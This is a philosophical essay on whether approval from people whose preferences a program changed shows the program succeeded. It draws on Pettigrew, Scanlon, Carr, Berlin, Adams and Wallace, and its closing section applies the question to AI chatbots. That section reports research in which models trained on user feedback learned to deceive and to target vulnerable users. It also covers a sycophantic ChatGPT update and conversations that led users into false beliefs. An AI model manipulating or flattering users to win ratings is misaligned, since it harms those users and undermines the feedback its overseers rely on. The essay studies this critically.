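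A change of preference deserves more authority when people had the freedom and the means to make up their own minds. Punishment takes away that freedom, and people who have met too few ideas lack the means to judge. Someone who encounters a thing against their will can still decide what to think of it. The pupil spent years with books and could have ended up bored by them, but the villager was afraid and heard only one side.

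This test explains the two cases better than the earlier ones, but it is harder to apply to ordinary schooling. Hill pupils who read a great deal of lowland poetry, and none in their own language, attend closely to something real and may come to love it for good reasons, but they cannot compare it with poetry they have never read. Pettigrew's verdict on Holt concerns a later choice. A hill graduate's love of the lowland language may be a good basis for deciding how to bring up her own children, but it does not excuse the state's pressure on her.

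### Weighing the earlier self against the later one

These tests are all ways to decide whether the changed person's preference counts, or how fully it is her own. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks instead how a person should choose when she expects her values to change. Pettigrew argues that she chooses on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree, so she should take a weighted average of their values.

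Suppose a program will change a woman's values. Without it, her earlier self rates her life at 5, and so does the later self she would become. With it, her earlier self rates her life at 2 and her later self rates it at 7. If the later self has weight *w* and the earlier self has the rest, the value of the life with the program is

2(1 − *w*) + 7*w* = 2 + 5*w*

This is greater than 5 only if *w* is greater than 0.6.

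| Weight of the later self | Life with the program | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |

The woman's life and opinions are the same in every row, so whether the program wins depends only on the weights. A ministry that surveys only graduates and treats their answers as final gives the later self a weight of 1, while a critic who cites only the petitions people signed beforehand gives it a weight of 0.

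Pettigrew limits the weights. Every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, and so may a future self who will bear most of the consequences. People may also give less weight to a self whose values seem alien to them. These limits favour the pupil, who at seven has almost her whole life ahead of her, and give the villager's forty years some protection. But they still permit a wide range of weights, which could extend both above and below 0.6.

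*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) applies the idea to governments that nudge people. Nudging means influencing a choice without removing any option, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and clear thinking. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later saw a problem with this test, because people can easily come to approve of a nudge that changes their values.

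Asking people both before and after a change is not enough. In one of Pettigrew's examples, somebody rates life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. Becoming a parent would make this person value life in general much less, and rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. The person would prefer parenthood both before and after, but if the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores only 99. Childlessness scores 120, because a person who stayed childless would go on rating it at 120. A program could likewise win a majority before and after it took effect, and still leave people valuing their lives far less.

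Pettigrew therefore requires the weighted average to favour the nudge both before and after it, using the weights the person sets at each time. Suppose the woman in the table always gives her current self three quarters of the weight. Before the program, she values the life it offers at 3.25, so she would refuse it. The program therefore fails Pettigrew's requirement, even though she values that life at 5.75 afterwards.

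In Pettigrew's method, only the selves that would exist in a life rate it. The villager's low opinion of the life she lost therefore doesn't count, and the officials gain nothing by teaching her to despise it. But they gain by making her more enthusiastic about her new life. If her later self rated that life at 20 instead of 7, the program would win with a weight of only about 0.17 on that self. More thorough indoctrination would then look like a larger benefit, unless we first use one of the other tests to decide whether the later self deserves its weight.

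The ratings may also not be comparable, because education can raise the standards by which people judge. Pettigrew describes a novelist who knows that writing her book would give her higher literary standards, which the book would not meet. She will regret her choice whether or not she writes it. Schooling could similarly raise the pupil's standards, so the pupil's 7 might reflect a better life than an 8 from someone who had never read about other ways to live.

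Many people have never set any weights, and a seven-year-old certainly has not. Pettigrew would allow a government to nudge such people only if it has strong evidence that they would set their weights in a way that favours the nudge. Without that limit, governments could shape their citizens' aims, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. This standard is hard to meet even for a menu, and a compulsory program removes options that a nudge leaves open. Somebody has to decide for a child, but a ministry that chooses the weights itself can justify almost any program whose graduates are pleased with it.

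### Does a better life need endorsement?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who described parental paternalism as a wager) thought that the state cannot improve people's lives by forcing on them things they see no value in. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he accepts this endorsement constraint and rejects the additive view, on which a good activity improves a person's life even without her endorsement, and her endorsement improves it further. Will Kymlicka defends the constraint in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), and elsewhere argues that a state can force a woman to attend church and go through the motions of prayer, but that this doesn't improve her life if she thinks prayer is pointless.

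Dworkin does not count an endorsement as genuine if the state secured it by methods, such as threats or brainwashing, that weaken a person's ability to think critically about the change. Otherwise the state could satisfy the constraint by forcing the woman to pray and then conditioning her to approve. The villager's approval therefore does not count, however sincere it is. Dworkin is more relaxed about brief and limited compulsion of children. A child whose parents make her practise music will probably come to endorse it, and if she never does, she has lost little. Reading lessons fit this description better than a whole childhood in schools that punish pupils for speaking a particular language.

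Strict perfectionists deny that a better life needs endorsement at all. Even if the pupil had never come to care about reading, she could still read the label on a medicine bottle and understand more of the world, and a perfectionist who regards knowledge as an objective good will say her life was better for it. A doctor who privately thinks her work worthless has still spent her life curing people. Those who require endorsement can reply that her work was good for her patients rather than for her, but it seems odd to say that such an achievement adds nothing to her own life.

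Neither side gives a government any reason to manufacture approval. Manipulated approval does not meet Dworkin and Kymlicka's condition, and the strict perfectionist sets no such condition, so for them approval is unnecessary and validates nothing. The pupil's endorsement is genuine, but even on Dworkin's view, reading improves her life only if it is also worth doing.

### When to trust the approval

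Although these philosophers disagree about what makes a preference a person's own, several of their theories recommend the same practical checks.

For a change of preference to deserve authority, the person should know about the alternatives. Mill's judges have experienced both pleasures, Khader wants people to reconsider in better conditions, and Pettigrew distrusts preferences formed where other ideas were missing. Taylor partly disagrees, arguing in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous. Even if he is right, a hill graduate who has never heard of two-language schools is poorly placed to judge whether they would have been better. A pollster could tell her about the schools across the border before asking which system she prefers.

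People should also be free to dissent and to leave. Elster suggested that if a person is free to do something and equally free not to do it, her wish to do it cannot be an adjustment to necessity. Dworkin and Pettigrew also worry about threats, because threats interfere with a person's judgment. People must be able to use the freedom they have. If a villager may legally emigrate but has no money and speaks only the hill language, the ministry should not count her staying as a choice in its favor.

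Finally, approval should survive when people learn how the state produced it. Approval produced by what Colburn calls covert influence would fail this test, while Enoch allows people to make a suspect preference their own by endorsing it once they know how it arose. Williams's Critical Theory Principle also supports the test. A researcher could apply it by telling a random half of hill graduates what the ministry left out of their schoolbooks. If 70 per cent of the others approve of the schools but only 45 per cent of the informed group do, much of the approval depended on what people did not know. The researcher should also give the informed group the ministry's defence, because a one-sided account may itself be propaganda.

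Even approval that meets all three conditions could be wrong. The villager might move abroad, read the centre's files and still despise her language, just as the woman in Enoch's example might still defend her hunger. The conditions also cannot help where nobody can make an informed choice beforehand, as with a child of seven. But they should make it harder for bad programs to win approval. When 85 of 100 good programs and 75 of 100 bad ones were approved, an approved program had only a 53 per cent chance of being good. If the conditions reduced these numbers to 70 and 25, the chance would rise to 74 per cent.

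## Do majorities or later generations have the authority to call a program a success?

People who approve of a program speak only for themselves, even when their approval is free and well informed. In the earlier count of 1,000 people, 730 approved of a program and 270 did not, and most of the 120 people it hurt worst were among the 270. Even if all 730 had known the alternatives and been free to object, their approval would not show that they had the authority to call the program a success on everyone's behalf.

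### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total well-being it produces, whoever receives it. If the program gave each of the 880 people in the majority 3 points of well-being and took 10 points from each of the other 120, the total would rise by 2,640 − 1,200 = 1,440 points, and a utilitarian would call the program a success. This reasoning isn't necessarily callous, because nearly every useful policy, even building a road, leaves somebody worse off. A government that refused to weigh the gains of many against the losses of a few could do very little.

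Utilitarians don't give majorities any special authority, because a vote gives the same weight to someone who saves a few minutes on her commute as to someone who loses a child. If each of the 120 had lost 30 points, the total would have fallen by 960, and a utilitarian would call the program a failure even though 730 people still approved of it.

Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore "the separateness of persons". A woman who has a tooth out suffers today to spare herself toothache next week. Utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person like her. But when a teacher canes a hill child and a lowland official finds his paperwork easier, the official's relief does nothing for the child.

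### Objecting one person at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a test that respects this separateness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis for an informed and unforced agreement. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so the 880 cannot add their small gains together. But a person can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

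The table applies a simplified version of the test to three options. A person's complaint against an option is how much better off she would be under her best option.

| Option | Each of the 880 | Each of the 120 | Total | Largest complaint by one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Harsh program | +3 | −10 | +1,440 | 10 |
| Mild program | +1 | −1 | +760 | 2 |

A utilitarian would choose the harsh program. On Scanlon's test, any of the 120 could reject it, even if the majority numbered 880,000. But none of them could reject the mild program, although it leaves them slightly worse off, because every other option gives somebody a larger complaint. The harsh program would become acceptable if it were the only way to stop an epidemic in which each of the 880 would lose 15 points.

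People can object to more than effects on their well-being. A person can object to a rule that distributes burdens by race, even if a lottery would have given her the same burden, because the rule is disrespectful to her. So a hill graduate whose income doubled can still object that her teachers treated her language as a defect.

People can also object to secrecy. The Encyclopedia discusses city officials who must remove hazardous waste. If they warn the public, more people will get hurt, because some will come to look. Scanlon's followers, who call themselves contractualists, think the officials must still warn people, since everyone has reason to object to officials who hide important information because they think people can't handle it. Similarly, a Greenlandic woman can object to a doctor who fitted her with a coil without asking, even if she would have chosen one.

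Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, not what they actually reject. The split between the 730 people who approved and the 270 who withheld approval therefore doesn't show whether the program was acceptable.

The ban on pooling complaints works well in some cases and badly in others. Politika, an online encyclopaedia, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who has an accident in a transmitter room during a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks rescuers should stop the broadcast to end Jones's agony, however many viewers miss the game. But Politika also describes a sailor who can save either one person from a flooding island or two people from another. Most of us think the sailor should save the two, although neither of them has a stronger complaint than the person on the other island.

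Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, devised a harder case. Unless we act, a woman called Blue and a million other people will die at 30. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including her, live to 35. Blue could complain that she would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others could complain of losing only five under the first. Yet Parfit thought it clearly false that we should give all the extra years to Blue. People who run public health programs often face choices of this kind.

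Some philosophers let people add up smaller complaints only when each is serious enough to compete with the largest. On this view, the sailor could count lives, but the viewers still could not outvote Jones. In a doctoral thesis, van Gils (2019) argues that every version of this view works only with at most two competing groups. His own alternative can handle any number of groups, but gives up Scanlon's verdict about Jones. The two-group limit matters here because a state program usually affects many groups, as the hill schools affected lowlanders, pupils, emigrants and the printer who lost his trade.

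Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still finds the idea of justifying our actions to others appealing, but now suspects that developing a specific moral theory from it was a mistake. We can reach a limited conclusion about majorities without a complete theory. We can decide between harms of similar gravity by counting the people affected, but a slightly easier life for 880 people does not outweigh the complaint of someone the state has sterilised.

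### Would the harmed have a veto?

If every grave complaint could block a program, states would have to abandon many that almost everyone accepts. Imagine a disease that would infect everyone in a country of 10 million and kill one in every 1,000. A vaccine prevents it but kills one person in a million. Compulsory vaccination would kill about 10 people and save nearly 10,000. Nobody can suffer a much larger loss than those 10 people, so they might seem to have reasonable grounds for rejecting the program.

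They could not, for two reasons. First, nearly 10,000 other people would have an equally grave complaint against leaving the disease alone. Second, a policy can be justifiable to people *ex ante*, before they know how it will turn out for them, even if they have a complaint *ex post*, once they know. Each citizen starts with a far lower risk of death under the program than without it. Scanlon originally favoured the ex post view, but according to the Encyclopedia he and most other contractualists now favour the ex ante view or a mixture of the two. If they held only the ex post view, they would have to forbid driving, because it is almost certain to kill some blameless pedestrian.

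A state may have reason to compel vaccination even though it is good for people. Once nearly everyone else has had the vaccine, one more person might be safer without it, because she is unlikely to catch the disease. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a lawn that will survive if nine people in ten keep off it. Someone can still object to a rule that lets a privileged group walk on the grass, because the exemption is arbitrary. A person who wants everyone else to take the risk of vaccination while she avoids it is asking for a similar privilege.

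A sincere objector has a better case. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, debris from a plane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who wanted none of the benefits of flying. One answer is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefited from a society that lets people live by their own values, even at a small risk to others. That answer is less convincing for someone who objects to vaccination on principle, since the law stops her from living by her own values. The state might more easily justify keeping her child out of school during an outbreak than holding the child down for an injection.

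It also matters whether officials know whom they will hurt. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for each pedestrian killed, but far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see. A state may likewise be able to justify using a vaccine that will kill 10 unknown people without being able to justify giving it to a child whose doctor knows she is fatally allergic.

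The main difference between vaccination and several of the programs considered earlier is that those programs did not give everyone the same odds. When the hill country passed its language law, a hill child did not face the same odds as a lowland child. The government knew which families would lose their language, just as Swedish officials knew which kinds of people they wanted to sterilise. A defender could reply that before birth anyone might have turned out to be a hill child. But if we may always go back to a point where nobody knows who they will be, the ex ante test gives nearly the same answers as utilitarianism.

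Giving too much weight to people who are known in advance to lose from a program also causes problems. In one of the Encyclopedia's cases, 100 people are working in a field with an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to be seriously injured unless another person, Z, disarms it. Disarming it will give Z pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of injury, so Z's expected loss is larger than any worker's. Most people still think Z should disarm the mine. So a group that knows it will bear a modest cost, such as a higher tax, can't veto a program merely because nobody can yet name the people it will save.

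### Carr and Berlin on the cost of progress

A government that cannot justify its program to the people who bear its burdens may appeal instead to the judgment of later generations. The British historian E. H. Carr gave this appeal some support in *What Is History*, a set of lectures published in 1961, though he admits that "those who pay the cost are rarely those who reap the benefits". His examples include the Chinese labourers who worked in foreign-owned factories and South African mines, and did not live to enjoy whatever the Chinese revolution achieved.

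Carr noticed that historians of Britain's industrial revolution describe the child labour and the peasants driven off the land, yet almost none conclude that the country should not have industrialised. He planned to treat the collectivisation of Soviet farms similarly, as part of the harm done by industrialisation, and expected people to accuse him of cynicism. He also pointed out that inaction harms people. A government that decides not to build schools harms the children who will never learn to read, though nobody is likely to investigate that harm.

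Carr thought later historians can come closer to an objective judgment. His example is Otto von Bismarck, who united Germany in 1871. A historian writing in the 1880s could admire the new state, but one writing in the 1920s knew about the First World War. Carr says it is hard to write history about Hitler or Stalin while hundreds of thousands of their victims are alive, because we can't easily put aside our other reasons for judging them. He has a point, but by the time later historians write, the witnesses best able to correct them have died.

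Carr thought that people can define the goals of progress only as they advance towards them, and can confirm that the goals were worthwhile only by attaining them. In *Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (1962), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that such goals are simply whatever happens to occur, which makes every winner right. Carr denied that whatever exists is right, and he allowed that an apparent failure might contribute to a later achievement. But he accepted that history is largely a success story, concerned with people who achieved something. Judging programs that way would invite survivorship bias.

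Carr wrote that every civilised society imposes sacrifices on the living for the sake of the unborn. Berlin asked in response who would sacrifice whom, on what scale, and for how remote a future. Berlin (1988) returned to the subject in a lecture, *On the pursuit of the ideal*. He observes, in a passage quoted by Philosophy Break, that we can be sure of the sacrifice, while the ideal people die for "remains unrealized".

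This is partly a point about probability. If a program is certain to make the living 100 points worse off and has a 10 per cent chance of making their descendants 800 points better off, the expected gain is only 80 points, which is less than the loss. In the one case in ten where it works, the descendants will see a net gain of 700 and may praise their ancestors' foresight, although the gamble was a bad one. Berlin's questions don't rule out sewers or forests, which burden the living somewhat and benefit people not yet born, but they are much harder to answer for collectivisation, where the state took lives for a distant benefit it could not guarantee.

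### Descendants who owe their existence to the program

Later generations also have a personal reason to be glad of a program, because they may owe their existence to it. In the hill country, a girl named Mira learns the lowland language because of the law of 1960, and trains as a nurse in the capital. In 1974 she meets an electrician on her ward, and in 1978 they have a daughter. Without the law, Mira would probably have married someone from her own valley. Even if she had met the electrician anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different time, from a different egg and sperm, and had a different child. The man she would have married in the valley also marries someone else, so his children owe their existence to the law too, though he never went to the new schools.

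The effect spreads quickly, because a child would be born both with and without the law only if both her parents would be. If half of one generation would have been born either way, and people choose partners without regard to this, then the same is true of at most a quarter of that generation's children, one in 16 of its grandchildren, and one in 256 of its great-grandchildren. The real shares would be smaller, since the same couples would also have to meet and conceive at the same moments.

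Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. If Mira's daughter has a life worth living, she can't say that the law made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. She can hardly wish the law had never existed either, unless she is willing to wish away herself and everyone she loves who was born after it. But the people born under two-language schools would have had just as good a reason to be glad of those schools, so we can't tell from either group's gladness which schools were better.

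In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979), the American philosopher Robert Adams draws on Parfit's then unpublished ideas to discuss why God might allow evil. Adams writes that his parents would probably never have met without the First World War. He concludes that the war did not wrong him, but he does not conclude that it was good, since most of its victims were already alive when it began.

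Adams also denies that an act must harm some particular future person to be wrong. If we use up all the oil and coal, the people of 2140 may exist only because we did. Adams thinks we should conserve fuel anyway, mainly because we should care what kind of society we leave. Similarly, a hill parent in 1960 could object to a future in which no child could speak to her grandparents, without knowing which children would be born.

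Adams imagines a society that has long made its members pay to raise the next generation. He thinks it is not unfair to ask people who complain about paying to continue the policy, because they owe their own existence to it. He applies this reasoning only when the benefit is part of what the policy is for, and the population policy exists to create new people. If a rule happened to keep you off a plane that crashed, that would not make it fair to go on applying the rule to you. So a ministry can't use Adams's argument to tell Mira's daughter that she exists because of the language law and should accept it for her own children, since her existence is an accidental result of that law.

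Adams thinks people can have a similar reason to be glad of things that happened after they were born. Helen Keller, the American writer, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Adams doubts that she had reason as an adult to wish for the life she would otherwise have had, even if it would have been happier, because it would have contained almost none of the friendships and projects she cared about. The later an event comes, the more a person's actual life has in common with the life they would have had without it. A woman who entered the hill schools at six may therefore have little reason to wish for the life she lost, while a man who was forty when the law took away his work may have a great deal.

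Adams does not think these reasons for gladness justify what happened. He writes that when we judge someone who acts, what was preferable beforehand generally matters most. He also thinks it would be "terribly callous" if gratitude for our own existence removed all our sorrow and outrage at past evils, and recommends ambivalence instead.

### Being unable to regret a wrong

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks that attachment commits us to more than Adams's ambivalence suggests. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) describes his 2013 book as a study of attitudes to things we can no longer change. He explains in *Replies* that it concentrates on two opposite extremes, all-in regret and unconditional affirmation. Roughly, all-in regret is wishing, on balance, that something had not happened, and unconditional affirmation is preferring, on balance, that it did happen, even given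 everything it required.

By loving her daughter, Mira affirms her daughter's existence. Her daughter could not have existed without the language law, so Wallace thinks Mira is committed to affirming the law too, and cannot regret it all things considered. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. Mira can still regret things about the period that her daughter's existence did not depend on. For example, if her teacher's cruelty made no difference to whom she met or when, she can wish that he had been kinder.

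Wallace's *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016) traces the idea to Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck". Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. If he becomes a great painter, he may be unable to wish he had stayed, but he may still be unable to justify his choice to his family. A state that has made a country rich through other people's losses is in much the same position.

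Wallace accepts that affirming an act is different from approving of the decision. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The View from Here* says he thinks we can be "unable to regret actions of ours that were unjustifiable at the time". So Mira can judge that the government should never have passed the language law, even if she is unable to regret that it did.

Critics find parts of this hard to accept. In the London Review of Books' *The View from Here*, Thomas Nagel calls the book "occasionally outrageous" and its conclusions radical. According to *Can We Intend the Past*, Wallace holds that love involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever its object required, even wrongs we should not be willing to bring about. But nobody can bring about the past, so it is unclear what this willingness consists of. López (2023), in *Regrettable experiences and the affirmation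 of life*, discusses the split Wallace finds between our affirmative attitudes and our considered judgments.

A heart transplant recipient is glad to be alive, and she is alive only because her donor died in a car crash. Wallace might say that her gladness commits her to preferring that the crash happened. She could reply that if she had been at the roadside beforehand, she ought to have warned the driver, even knowing that she would then not get the heart. Whether or not Wallace is right, her gladness gives her no reason to think that the crash was right.

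A survey could separate these attitudes by asking Mira's daughter whether she is glad the law existed, whether the government was right to pass it, and whether another government should do the same to other people's children. She could answer yes, no and no without contradicting herself. A researcher who asked only the first question might report her as a supporter of the law.

### What later generations can judge

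Later generations can nevertheless know more about a program's effects than the people who lived through its early years. An inspector in 1970 could not know whether hill graduates would find good jobs or their children would learn the old language. By 2020 a researcher could compare three generations on both sides of the border. She might also read government files that were secret in 1960. If the files showed that ministers had rejected bilingual schools to save money, she could discount their claim that no alternative existed.

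Hindsight is less reliable for judging the decision itself, because luck can make a reckless choice turn out well or a sensible one turn out badly. A historian must therefore work out what officials could have known at the time, which is hard once she knows the outcome. She also cannot settle the victims' complaints for them, just as a young Russian who respects Stalin cannot forgive him on behalf of the people he had shot.

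### The verdict of the people harmed

Victims of a program often know things that nobody else does, such as whether they signed a form freely or what a punishment did to them. But they can know this without knowing what the program did overall, so their verdict shouldn't automatically be final. A man who left school with no qualifications may blame the lowland lessons for his poverty, although people from two-language schools in equally remote valleys became just as poor. He is an excellent witness to the lessons, but we would learn more about the causes of his poverty by comparing the two groups.

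Victims can also disagree with each other. Suppose that, of 50 people who attended a hill boarding school, 30 condemn it, 12 say it rescued them from violent homes, and eight don't want to discuss it. A headline that 60 per cent of victims condemn the school would repeat the problem of majority rule on a smaller scale. The 12 can give up their own complaints but not anyone else's, and the 30 have no right to insist that the 12 call themselves victims. The two groups may not disagree about the facts, since the same school could be a refuge for one child and a disaster for another. An inquiry that publishes both accounts, with what it knows about the pupils' homes, is more useful than one that declares one group right.

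Being harmed can change what people say about the harm. Fear or shame may lead a witness to play it down, as the re-educated villager would. Anger may lead another to blame a program for everything that later went wrong in her life. Compensation gives some people a reason to exaggerate, though former officials also have reputations to protect.

The canings induced hostility just as the schools induced approval, but there is less reason to distrust the hostility. The state had a motive and the means to teach pupils to approve, whereas it had no motive to teach them to complain. Many complaints also concern events that investigators can check. A woman may be wrong about the year of a caning, but a punishment book or a classmate could confirm that it happened. Her experience would give much less support to a claim that all hill people would have been happier without the schools.

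Some victims left no testimony, and other people may be tempted to attribute their own opinions to them. Scanlon's test is a more modest way to take these victims into account, because a complaint can be reasonable even if nobody survives to make it. We don't know what the residents of Vipeholm thought of the sugar trials, but any whose teeth the researchers ruined could reasonably have objected.

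## What does this imply for AI systems that influence what people want?

A company that judges its chatbot by users' approval has the same problem as the hill ministry. Suppose users can give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the company trains the chatbot to earn more thumbs-up. Approval can rise because the answers get better at giving people what they already want, or because the conversations change what people want or believe, so that they approve of answers they would once have rejected. The company can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

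The second kind of increase can happen without anyone at the company intending it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software generates many answers, scores them, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If changing users' minds raises the score more than helping them does, training will tend to produce a chatbot that changes their minds.

### How a company differs from a state

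No law forces anyone to use a chatbot, whereas hill parents had no choice about the schools. People who can leave usually have less reason to complain. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter has not agreed to let it change her values, and she can't object to an influence she hasn't noticed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies already hold power that the public experiences as almost governmental, for example when they moderate online speech.

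A perfectionist state has a view of the good life that it can at least defend, but a company that trains a chatbot on approval doesn't need one. The chatbot could turn a user into a conspiracy theorist even if nobody thought conspiracy theories were good for him.

A chatbot can give each user a different answer, whereas every pupil in a hill school reads the same textbook. It is unclear how much this adds to the chatbot's influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two findings. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025.

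Companies can also act much faster than states. China took six years to introduce its new politics textbooks, while OpenAI once rolled out a new version of ChatGPT in two days and withdrew it in about one. A company can give two versions to random groups of users and compare the results, which no ministry did with the hill schools. It can therefore learn far more about what would have happened without a change, provided it measures something other than approval.

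### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem in mathematical form. Engineers usually describe a decision problem by listing the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next, and a reward for every step. The best strategy has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state. Two versions of the same person can then give the same action different rewards, and the mathematics does not determine which version's rewards should count.

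In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. The table shows how each version of Bob rates each action.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over ten steps, the totals depend on whose ratings we use.

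| Ratings used | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If Bob judges each step as it happens, the first exposure scores −100 and each of the other nine scores +100, for a total of 800. Converting him gives the higher total after three steps, 100 against 30. If Bob judges everything at the end, one step is enough, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at +100. The ministry judged the hill schools this second way when it surveyed the people they had taught.

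Bob's initial ratings protect him only if somebody measured them before he changed. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, his "original" preferences favour showing him conspiracy theories for ever. If he lost interest, the best strategy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

They argue that common training methods resemble the two objectives that favour converting Bob. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period uses people's reactions at each moment. The standard way to train chatbots is to have people compare finished answers. This is closer to judging at the end, because an answer may have influenced the person who rates it. These resemblances are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions.

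A defender of moment-by-moment ratings could argue that Bob is better off because 800 is more than 100, but this assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him. The original Bob might protest that he would have given the first exposure −10,000 if he had known how the system would use his rating. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

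Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. When Diana is tired, her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes at the time and welcomes once she has more energy. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the system convert Bob. No rule based only on the ratings and the effects of each action can allow one and forbid the other, because the two cases are identical in both respects. The pupil who learned to read and the villager who came to despise her language could also give identical answers in a survey. To tell such cases apart, we need other information, such as whether the person knew about the alternatives and was free to disagree.

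### How far ahead a system plans

One way to protect Bob is to have the system consider only the next step. Converting him then scores 110 points lower than doing nothing, so the system leaves him alone. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores later effects will show it. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

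An AI system that plans further ahead has more to gain from gradual persuasion. Carroll and colleagues prove this for problems where a person has two versions and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the changed person's average rating is higher than the best average the unchanged person could give, the best strategy over a long enough period is to change the person, however many points are lost at first. For example, a permanent change that loses 1,000 points and then adds one point a day makes up the loss in under three years. So no planning horizon is safe in general, although one may suit a particular product.

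### Flattering the few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes a later experiment that trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive ways to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately.

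An average rating would hide this pattern. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and 20 of them are vulnerable. Before training, 10 of the 20 approve of it, as do 784 of the other 980. If the chatbot then learns to manipulate the vulnerable users until all 20 approve, overall approval rises from 79.4 to 80.4 per cent. The company would see a small improvement, and a tester who used the chatbot normally would notice nothing wrong.

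The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in commercial products. But it makes Bob's case less hypothetical, because nobody told the models to look for vulnerable people.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check.

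A few expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of those it used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the company began restoring the old version the next day.

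The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can win approval without serving people better, but much weaker evidence that the update changed what people wanted. Most people enjoyed praise before April 2025, so the chatbot could have earned better ratings just by giving them more of it. Some users may have come to see their anger or their plans differently, but OpenAI did not report measuring this.

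### How users rated the conversations that distorted their judgment

A study of the chatbot Claude comes closer to measuring such changes. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, make a value judgment that did not reflect her own values, or act against her values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

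The researchers distinguish the potential for such harm from signs that it happened. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million, and severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

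Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. Some had come to believe in conspiracies against them, and most of these users still did when the conversation ended. Others had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to explain how its advice turned out.

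Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up compared with all rated interactions |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| User adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User made a value judgment untrue to her own values | Much lower |
| User acted against her own values | Much lower |

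People who had adopted a false belief rated the conversation unusually well. Someone who thinks a chatbot has helped uncover a plot against him has reason to be grateful, so his approval is no evidence that it helped him. Ratings were low when users could see what had gone wrong.

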